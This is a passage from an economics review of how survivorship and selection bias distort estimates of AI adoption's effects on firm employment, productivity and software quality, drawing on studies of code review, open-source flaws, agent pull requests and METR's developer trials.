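The easiest test is to apply each study's method to the other's data. Danish researchers could use firms that first reported AI in 2025 as controls for the 2023 adopters, and follow both groups to the end of 2024 without removing any trend. If the gap stayed near 6%, extrapolating a trend could not be the cause. If it disappeared, the original estimate would probably reflect a slowdown that was coming anyway. Ramp's economists could remove each firm's earlier trend and see whether they still get 10.2%.

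Ramp could also test the funding explanation by adding the dates of investment rounds and comparing firms that raised money at about the same time. More simply, it could repeat the analysis for firms without venture capital, which made up about two thirds of adopters. Payroll records for the same firms would show whether online profiles overstate growth.

None of this would remove firms' choice to adopt. The contract-review design does so for large companies, and Raymond and Dillon point out that other software vendors also review contracts on fixed schedules. The design would work less well for small firms, whose owners can buy a subscription in a few minutes without waiting for a review. The two studies conflict most over small firms, so a lottery would be more useful there. Ramp could offer a large discount on an AI subscription to a randomly chosen half of its customers without AI, then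 follow both halves through payroll records for two years, including any firm that leaves Ramp. If the discount raised AI use by 30 percentage points, a 3% rise in headcount would imply that using AI raises headcount by about 10%, close to the American estimate, while a 3% fall would imply that it lowers headcount by about 10%, close to the Danish one.

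## Firms missing from the data

The discount lottery proposed for Ramp's customers would have to keep tracking firms after they leave Ramp, because firms that drop out of a dataset usually differ from those that stay. A firm may leave because it closed, shrank or switched to another card company, and using AI can make any of these more or less likely.

Suppose 100 firms adopt AI, and each would have a productivity index of 100 without it. AI raises productivity by 10% at half of them and lowers it by 10% at the other half, and the firms whose productivity fell then close. The average effect is zero, but a researcher who collects data a year later finds only the 50 surviving adopters, at 110, and estimates a gain of 10%.

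Missing firms can also make the estimated effect of AI too small. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 100 don't. In each group, 80 firms start with a productivity of 100 and 20 weaker firms start at 75, and any firm below 80 after a year closes. AI raises productivity by 10% at every adopter, while productivity at the other firms doesn't change. The weak adopters reach 82.5 and stay open, so adopters average 104.5. The weak firms without AI close, and the rest average 100. Comparing the surviving firms gives an estimate of 4.5%, less than half the true effect.

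Comparing each firm with its own past gives the right answer when AI rescues weak firms, because every surviving adopter rose by 10% and every surviving non-adopter stayed level. It gives the wrong answer when AI drives firms out of business, because the firms that fell by 10% have closed and the surviving adopters still show a 10% rise.

### Where studies lose firms

Among manufacturers still in the data in 2021, McElheran and colleagues found that those using AI in 2017 had grown faster over the four years. They measure growth as the change in employment divided by the average of the first and last year's employment. A firm that closes has a growth rate of −200%, so one closure outweighs many small gains. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8 percentage points more employment growth. If it was also associated with four extra closures per 1,000 firms, the average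 gain would be zero (0.004 × 200 = 0.8). Two or three extra closures per 1,000 firms would cancel the gain in sales growth.

The estimates of early losses also rely on surviving plants. The 2021 survey reached only plants still operating, and the comparison of 2012 with 2017 requires records from both years. If adopting AI caused the worst-hit plants to close, the early losses were larger than the estimated 1–2%, and the recovery was weaker than it appears. This problem probably affects the results for young firms most, since they close more often than old ones.

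Acemoglu and colleagues traced employment back to 1978 at sites belonging to firms that operated in 2018. Their employment measure allows zeros, so a site can stay in the data in a year when it has no workers. But a firm that closed in 1995 never received the survey, so its sites are missing. Tracing survivors backwards exaggerates growth. Suppose ten shops open in 1980 with 20 workers each, and by 1990 five have closed and five have grown to 40. Total employment is unchanged, but employment at the five survivors has doubled.

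The absence of failed firms only slightly weakens the finding that today's adopters were larger long before they adopted, since today's studies also compare survivors. It is a bigger problem for the conclusion that automation had small or negative effects on employment. A firm that bought robots in 2005 and failed in 2012 is missing from the data, and including it would lower the estimate further.

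Kharazian and colleagues add a firm to their Ramp sample after six consecutive months with at least $5,000 of spending, then count it only in months when it spends at least $5,000 and has at least five workers. A firm that shrinks from 27 workers to four therefore drops out of the sample, when it should appear as an 85% loss of workers. It returns if it meets both thresholds again.

Payments for AI count towards the $5,000 filter, so firms that use AI can stay in the sample with less other spending. A firm with 27 employees that spends $34 a month on AI for each of them pays about $900. With $4,100 of other spending it stays in the sample, while a firm without AI would drop out. This keeps some struggling adopters in the data and makes AI look worse, but losing the firms that shrink below five workers could make it look better. The rules could therefore bias the estimated 10.2% gain in either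 direction.

Startup samples often begin at a financing round. Kim and Koning's second sample contains startups that had closed their first venture financing, which excludes those that ran out of money before then and those that never needed investors. They found that teams at AI startups were 12% smaller. If AI helps founders reach a profit without investors, the sample leaves out the leanest AI startups, and the true gap is larger than 12%. If investors fund AI startups at an earlier stage because they are keen on AI, the AI group includes less developed companies, and the true gap is smaller.

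Gupta and colleagues chose their startups by founding year and needed staffing records from the fall of 2022 to measure exposure, which excluded startups that had closed by then. This limits which startups the results describe, but it can't bias the comparison the way a filter applied after adoption can, because ChatGPT had not yet appeared. Their statistical method for headcount also allows zeros, so a startup that closes later can stay in the data. Survivorship is a bigger concern for their evidence on output, because they could match only some of the startups to sales records and only 20% to GitHub, and startups that lasted are probably easier to find in both.

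### The last months of an event study

An event study plots an estimated effect against the time since adoption. The later points are based on fewer firms, because only early adopters have been observed for that long. The 57% gain in headcount at Ramp's intensive adopters after 24 months is one of these later points.

The sample rules of Kharazian and colleagues imply that that figure has a narrow basis. Their data end in February 2026, and a firm needs three months of AI spending to be assigned to an intensity group, so the last adopters in either group started in December 2025. Those firms are the only controls for November 2025, and later months have none. The estimate for month 24 can therefore use only firms that adopted by November 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

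As in the Irish study, the mix of cohorts changes along the plotted line. If firms that paid for AI early gained more than later adopters, the line would rise even if no firm's gain grew over time. Early adopters are also counted at month 24 only if they stayed above Ramp's thresholds until then.

Among the simulated firms in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, five adoption cohorts contribute to the estimate one year after adoption, but only one contributes five years after. The standard error more than triples over that span, from 0.004 to 0.013.

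Researchers can check for this by redrawing the line using only firms with a full 24 months of data. If the line still rises, the gains probably grow within firms. The check removes the effect of changing cohorts but worsens survivorship bias, because it keeps only firms that lasted.

### Firms that never enter the data

Many of the most detailed records of AI use come from a single bank, vendor or platform and cover only its customers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, so a business that uses only free tools counts as a non-adopter. An advantage of this rule is that it keeps businesses that tried AI and canceled among the adopters, since dropping them would leave only satisfied users.

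In these records, 10% of businesses founded in 2025 had adopted AI within six months, a share that the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach. Much of that difference must be due to timing, since there was little generative AI to buy when the 2019 cohort started.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured how much a platform's mix of users can distort results, though for occupations rather than firms. Researchers often use conversations with AI systems to score each occupation's exposure to AI, then test whether employment changed more in the exposed occupations. People in computing and mathematical jobs produce 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude but hold 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation workers produce 0.7% of conversations and hold 8.8% of jobs.

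Yin and Ogut built ten versions of such a score from several releases of Claude data and from Microsoft Copilot, and tested each with the same statistical method on the same US survey data for 2015–2024. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. It changed sign when they replaced Claude's consumer conversations with those of its business customers.

They then corrected for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's exposure score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. This ratio is about 9 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation. The correction shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% with the Claude data, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. With the Copilot data, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the effect shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

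This correction may remove too much. Programmers may talk to Claude more than cooks do partly because AI affects their work more, and reweighting removes that difference along with the distortion. The percentages also don't apply directly to studies of firms. But they are a serious concern for Bena and colleagues, who scored industries using Claude conversations from December 2024, although their scores rank industries much as other measures do.

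Surveys that draw firms from an official register avoid relying on a single platform, but they can reach only firms that still exist. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 2% of firms reported employment reductions, a figure that could not include companies that had cut all their jobs and closed.

### Counting closed firms as zero

The simplest correction is to keep closed firms in the data and record them as having no workers and no sales.

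| | Firms that close | Workers at each survivor | Growth among survivors | Growth with closed firms as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 55 | +10% | −1.0% |
| Other firms | 5 | 52 | +4% | −1.2% |

Among survivors, adopters grow by 6 points more than other firms. Once the closed firms count as zero, the gap is 0.2 points.

The correction works for employment and sales but not for productivity, because a closed firm has no output per worker. Researchers also need to know whether a missing firm actually closed. A startup bought by a larger company may disappear from the records just as a failed one would, and a firm that left Ramp may be doing well with another card provider.

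Counting closures as zero also works badly when the controls are firms that adopt later. A firm that first buys AI in 2025 must have stayed in business until then, while a firm that adopted in 2023 could have closed in 2024. AI would then look harmful even if it had no effect. Researchers would need controls that could also have closed, such as all firms that had not adopted by 2023, whether or not they adopted later.

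### Modelling exit and weighting

Economists who study productivity often model a firm's decision to close. *Selection Bias and Identification in Production Function Estimation* (Utamaru, 2026) explains the standard method, which Olley and Pakes introduced in 1996. It starts from the observation that a firm with a lot of equipment can survive at a level of productivity that would force a smaller firm to close. The surviving firms with a lot of equipment therefore include many unproductive ones, which makes equipment seem to contribute less to output than it does.

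Olley and Pakes first used a firm's investment to infer its productivity, assuming that more productive firms invest more. They then used each firm's equipment and investment to estimate its chance of surviving to the next year. Finally, they estimated how much equipment adds to output, adjusting for that chance so that they compared firms with similar risks of closure.

Hahn, Liao and Ridder proved in 2023 that the last step fails in the usual data. Economists normally calculate next year's equipment from this year's equipment and investment, and the same two numbers determine the chance of survival. Adjusting for survival therefore leaves nothing from which to estimate what equipment contributes. Utamaru solves this by adding a change in demand that arrives after the firm has committed to its equipment and staff but before it decides whether to close, so the change affects closure but not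 equipment.

In Japanese food processing, this correction raised the estimated contribution of equipment from 0.258 to 0.328, so 10% more equipment goes with about 3.3% more output instead of 2.6%. The average correction across 177 industries was much smaller, at 0.015, and not clearly different from zero.

These plants weren't studied for their use of AI, but the error could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, because AI users tend to own more equipment. If adopters have twice as much equipment as other firms and the estimate of its contribution is too low by 0.07, their TFP will look about 5% higher than it is (2 to the power of 0.07 ≈ 1.05). That error is larger than the 1–2% effects in the simpler manufacturing estimates, though comparing a firm with its own past would remove most of it.

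Weighting the surviving firms is easier. Researchers estimate each firm's chance of staying in the data from its size, age and earlier growth, then weight each survivor by the inverse of that chance. If half of the small young firms closed, each remaining one counts twice. This works when the survivors resemble the closed firms they stand in for. It doesn't help in the example of the 100 adopters, which all looked the same beforehand, because every survivor would count twice and the estimate would still be 10%.

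### Bounds

Researchers who don't know how the missing firms would have done can also calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. The economist David Lee proposed a widely used method for doing this in 2009.

Suppose a lottery gives AI to 100 of 200 firms, and after two years 90 firms with AI and 80 without are still operating. If AI never causes a firm to close, ten of the 90 survived because of AI, but nobody can tell which ten. Similar firms in the control group have closed. Lee's method drops the ten fastest-growing firms from the 90 and compares the rest with the surviving controls, which gives the lowest possible effect on growth. Dropping the ten slowest-growing firms instead gives the highest.

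Suppose ten of the 90 firms did not grow, 70 grew by 10% and ten grew by 40%, while the controls grew by 8% on average. The difference in average growth is 4.2 percentage points. It falls to 0.75 points without the ten fastest-growing firms and rises to 5.75 without the ten slowest. Ignoring sampling error, the effect on firms that would have survived either way lies between 0.75 and 5.75 points.

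The method assumes that AI affects firms' survival in only one direction. If AI helps some firms survive and causes others to fail, as it could if its effects vary as much as in the manufacturing data, the range may be wrong. The method also requires groups that were comparable at the start, so it is much more convincing in a randomized trial than in a study where firms chose to adopt.

Lee's method suits the trial with 515 startups, because about 70 of the 585 enrolled startups left before the analysis. If the lottery split the 585 evenly, the method would drop five control startups, because 260 remained in the control arm and 255 in the treated arm. If those five had no revenue, dropping them would raise the control average by 2%, and the treated arm's average revenue would be about 1.86 times the control arm's instead of 1.9 times. So the small difference in how many startups left can't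 explain the result. But the method assumes, without testing, that the two arms didn't lose different kinds of startups.

Yin and Ogut also report a range from the original estimate to the reweighted one. They assume that the tasks people bring to a platform distort the score in the same direction as the mix of occupations does.

### A simulation with a known answer

Researchers can't check these corrections in real data, because the true effect is unknown. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum simulated 20,000 firms in 40 industries from 2015 to 2025. The simulation calculated each firm's results with and without AI, using the same random shocks, so the true effect is known for every firm in every year.

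Firms close after bad shocks. Under the settings Agyekum lists, a firm at its usual productivity has about a 1% chance of closing in a given year, and a firm 20% below it has about an 18% chance. In the estimation sample, 92% of firms have data for every year.

Estimates of the average gain were almost exactly right despite the closures. Among the heaviest users of AI, the true gain was 8.15%. A standard difference-in-differences estimate was 7.95%, and one that also adjusted for the firms' earlier traits was 8.13%.

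The method was less accurate in estimating how much gains level off as firms become more exposed to AI, recovering only about 70% of the true leveling-off. Agyekum attributes the shortfall to random error in measuring exposure and to the loss of weak firms, without separating the two. The shortfall may also be mostly chance, since it is little more than one standard error. When he repeated the simulation 30 times with 6,000 firms each, the average error was zero to three decimal places, and a consistent shortfall of that size (0.004) would have shown up.

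The simulation is a mild test of survivorship, however. Generative AI never lowers a simulated firm's productivity, and the earlier kind of AI lowers it by only 2% in the year of adoption. Even if the full dip counted towards closure, a typical firm's yearly risk of closing would rise only from 1.1% to about 1.5%. A harder test would let AI harm half of the adopters, some badly enough to close, and check which corrections recover the true average effect.

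### Does adopting AI make a firm more likely to close?

There is little direct evidence on firm closures, and most of it concerns closely related outcomes. Castellacci lists a French study that found more volatile productivity growth at firms using AI in 2019, mainly at those that bought it rather than developed it. If firms close after bad years, greater volatility leads to more closures even when average growth is unchanged. It also leads to more outstanding successes, so the surviving firms would look especially good.

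Castellacci also lists work by Lu, Phillips and Yang, who linked Chinese firms' exposure to AI in 2010–2020 to records of entry, exit and mergers. They found that AI raised industry concentration, the share of business held by the largest firms. Concentration could rise because small firms closed or because large firms grew.

*Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025), however, reviews research in which AI reduced firms' financial risk by helping them recruit, raise money and become more productive. It also mentions that AI may encourage riskier strategies. Many distressed firms recover, and other firms close without ever appearing distressed in their accounts.

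SimpleClosure (2026), a company that helps startups shut down, reports that AI companies made up 14.4% of the firms it closed in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. Judging whether 14.4% is low requires knowing what share of startups are AI companies, which the report doesn't give. Their 86% share of US venture investment in the same six months is a poor substitute, because a few very large deals can account for most of the money. Many AI companies are also too new to have failed yet, since the median one that closed had been incorporated in 2024. And these companies sell AI, so their closures don't show how businesses that use it, such as bakeries or law firms, fare.

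The study of new firms in exposed US industries described earlier found no change in closures, but its data end less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The startup trial should eventually give randomized evidence on survival, though only for very young firms over a short period.

McElheran and colleagues linked firms' use of AI in 2017 to tax records held by the US Census Bureau, which cover nearly all private employers and show when a business stops reporting staff. Researchers could use the same records to compare the share of adopters that had closed by 2021 with the share among other firms of the same age, size and industry. A difference in closure rates of only 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI use would be enough to cancel the estimated employment gain.

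## What adoption does to quality

Quality has no common unit, unlike headcount, which researchers can measure the same way at every firm and record as zero when a firm closes. A bank may judge its software by outages and a game studio by players' ratings. Researchers have studied outcomes as different as service quality at Chinese online sellers and solo founders' engagement with their products after launch.

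AI also changes the mix of what a firm makes. Suppose a software team releases 90 routine changes and 10 difficult ones a month, and 2% of the routine changes and 20% of the difficult ones contain a fault. That is 3.8 faults in 100 changes. With AI, the team releases 190 routine changes and 10 difficult ones, with the same fault rate for each kind. It now has 5.8 faults in 200 changes, so its overall fault rate has fallen from 3.8% to 2.9%, although it does neither kind of work better.

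Finally, firms withdraw poor products, often before anyone scores them, which creates survivorship bias among products as well as firms. All three problems are easiest to study in software, because programmers' tools record every change, including rejected ones. Nearly all the evidence below therefore comes from software and may not apply to factories or law firms.

### More code and slower reviews

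*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows software from the first line of code to the finished feature. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineers are doing. They include code changes, meetings and tasks logged in Jira, a program for managing work.

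Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They estimated separate effects for coding assistants, which suggest code as a person types, and agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own.

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
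| Pull requests (changes submitted for a colleague's approval) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant, at most 12% |
| Total employment | No significant change | No significant change, a fall of at most 2.9% |

Even if finished work rose by the full 12%, that would be less than half the increase in the amount of code. The estimates are also consistent with a gain of 5% or 10%, so they don't show that agents added nothing. Finished tasks could also have become larger, which a simple count would miss. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. The estimate for engineers' jobs is much less precise than the one for total employment and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

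*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds that the gains similarly shrink from commits to releases among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Chen and Stratton trace the narrowing to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size, which suggests that the drafts were worse. The article also mentions that some companies tightened their approval rules after outages, which would produce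 more requests for changes even if the drafts were as good as before.

Worse drafts don't lead to worse products if reviewers catch every extra fault, though reviewing then takes more time. But a firm can also respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because people reviewed a smaller share of the code, the drop in comments is not evidence that the code improved.

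The share of changes that undo an earlier change did not rise there. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers did not follow it with bug fixes more often than with new features. These checks would detect a sudden, large drop in quality, but they would miss faults that take months to appear, as He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

AI review may not relieve reviewers much either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a multinational software company and found that those who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review.

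### Selection among one platform's customers

Every firm in Chen and Stratton's sample sends its engineering data to an analytics company. Their earlier paper on the same platform, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, used only clients that had opted into research. Such clients probably watch their bottlenecks more closely than most firms do, and some may have bought the analytics software because their projects were already running late.

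The firms also chose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that the time a firm spends on legal approval, security checks and small trials has little to do with its growth. It may have more to do with code review, since a company whose security staff need six months to approve a tool probably inspects code strictly too. If so, early adopters have lighter reviews, and the bottleneck could be worse at firms that adopted later.

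Chen and Stratton's design still seems to remove a good deal of selection bias. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports a simple correlation between full adoption of AI coding tools and 113% more pull requests, about five times Chen and Stratton's estimate of 23% for agents. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because Chen and Stratton's figure covers everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who rarely use the tools.

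Some firms may also be missing from the data. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November version of the paper that extends the data by five months, to August 2026, but covers only 655 firms, 63 fewer than the earlier version. A stricter rule for including firms could explain the drop. But if the 63 firms left Jellyfish, the paper would need to show that adopters and non-adopters left at similar rates.

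### Flaws in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code, so researchers can run the same checking program on all of them. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* for 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and 1,380 similar projects that did not. The program counts warnings about possible bugs, security holes and code that is hard to maintain. It also scores complexity, or how hard the code is for a person to follow.

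In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to agents, separating projects where agents were the first visible AI tool from projects that had already used an AI code editor. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked for design flaws in Java projects, such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. All three studies use difference-in-differences with matched controls.

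| Study | Adopting projects | Amount of code | Flaws | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Miller and colleagues | 806 | Lines added per month +29% | Warnings +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agents first | 401 | Lines added per month +77% | Warnings +18% | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, AI editor first | 117 | Lines added per month −6%, not significant | Warnings +19%, not significant | +43% |
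| Larsen and Moghaddam | 74 | Total code +12.8% | Design flaws +1.1%, not significant | Not measured |

The gain in speed after adopting Cursor was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

A project with twice as much code will usually have more warnings, even if each line is as good as before. When He, Miller and colleagues held the amount of code constant, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, so most of the extra warnings came from writing more code. Even with the amount of code held constant, the code was still about 9% more complex.

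Dividing flaws by the amount of code can make quality seem to improve when only the amount of code has grown. In the Java projects, flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but the number of flaws hardly changed, and the rate fell only because there was more code. (Dividing the two changes would give a fall of about 10%. Larsen and Moghaddam added one to every rate before taking logarithms, which makes the fall look smaller.) The project has improved if the extra code does something useful, but it is worse if the code is padding that someone has to maintain. Neither the count nor the rate can distinguish these cases, so a study should report both, along with a measure of what the software does for its users.

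Selection affects these studies too. Projects that had used an AI editor before agents already had significantly higher complexity than the controls two months before their first recorded agent change. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, and some of the 43% may have nothing to do with agents.

The Cursor and Java studies identify adopters mainly by the AI tool settings files in a project. Teams that write such files may be more careful than teams that don't. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links the files to a smaller decline in quality after adoption, so samples selected by these files may understate the harm to quality in an average project.

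The Cursor study also required at least ten stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, and counted them after most projects had adopted Cursor. It began with 3,306 projects that had Cursor files and kept the 806 that had enough stars and were still online. The sample therefore excludes any project whose code became so tangled that its owner gave up before it had ten stars. If Cursor made that outcome more common, the true increase in flaws is larger than 30%.

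### Rejected changes

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 from people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. It counts an accepted pull request as reverted if someone undid work on its most-changed file within 90 days. The last column below is the share of pull requests accepted multiplied by the share of accepted ones not reverted.

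| Author | Accepted | Reverted, of those accepted | Accepted and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |

Copilot's changes were about as good as people's if judged only by reverts. But projects accepted far fewer of them, so the revert rate covers a more heavily filtered group. The last column is also an imperfect measure, because a project may turn down a sound change it doesn't want, and some changes may still have been waiting for a decision. People also choose which tasks to give to which agent, so Codex may have had easier work. The agents are more than a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

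### Old code and new code

Code age, the time since a project began, is another form of vintage. It can differ from firm age, since a company founded in 1995 can start a new program in 2025. As in an old factory, much of what people know about old code is undocumented, so an AI tool can't read it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues could separate the age of the code from the age of the firm because the company they studied had both older and newer code. After developers adopted AI, their output of pull requests rose by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The difference is statistically significant, though the 12% rise alone is not. Firm age and founding cohort can't explain the difference, because all the code belongs to one company. However, the newer code also uses more modern programming languages and tools, so its age may not be the cause. The comparison covers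 only output, because the study does not break down its quality measures by the age of the code.

The open-source projects differ in age too. Half of the projects in the Cursor study were less than about 18 months old, while the Java projects averaged more than six years. Warnings rose sharply in the Cursor projects and design flaws did not rise in the Java projects, but the studies measured different flaws in different languages. Neither study tested whether the effect of AI on quality varies with the age of the code.

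### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial on mature projects. Between February and June 2025, it paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This estimate applies to the AI tools of early 2025.

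METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, less mature ones. If young code made AI more useful, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but the intervals are too wide to test this.

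METR considers the second trial unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, the average saving is 24%. If the developer holds back those two, the measured saving is only 10%.

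Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it was. Random assignment can't prevent either problem, because the first arises before assignment and the second after it. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the time AI saved.

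The trial also provides little evidence about quality. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. An hour saved by skipping tests is worth less than an hour saved while producing the same work, but measuring only time treats the two as equal.

### Measures that would settle it

Researchers have already run one small trial with much of the right design. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the plan in advance. Developers first wrote code with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers to extend one of these programs without AI, and measured how easily they could do it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no reliable difference in how efficiently the second group worked, whether or not the original developers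 had used AI. Ease of extension is a better measure of quality than a count of warnings, since it tests whether the next person can use the code. But one handover can't show what happens after a year of AI-written changes to a product with customers.

A company could run the longer version on its own software. It would group its projects by the age of their code and, within each group, use a lottery to decide when each project gets agents. To avoid METR's problem, developers on the waiting projects could keep their coding assistants. The trial would then measure only what agents add to assistants, but developers might agree to take part.

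Before the draw, the researchers would publish their measures, such as faults that customers report, hours spent on repairs, and the time an outside developer needs to add a set feature. They would count rejected and withdrawn changes as well as accepted ones. Scorers should not know which changes came from agents, but comments could reveal this. In Kraishan's data, the typical change by Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code contains explanatory comments, while the typical human change contains none. The researchers would have to remove the comments before scoring the code, and score the documentation separately.

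The main constraint would be the number of projects rather than the number of changes, because changes to the same project share the same team and the same old code. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 11.5% to 14.5%, the gap between people and Devin, takes about 2,000 accepted changes in each arm if the changes are independent. The company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied produced about 7,000 pull requests a month. The length of follow-up also matters. The existing studies follow code for between two weeks and about six months after a change or an adoption, and in the Java projects the gap in flaws per line was still widening in the sixth month.
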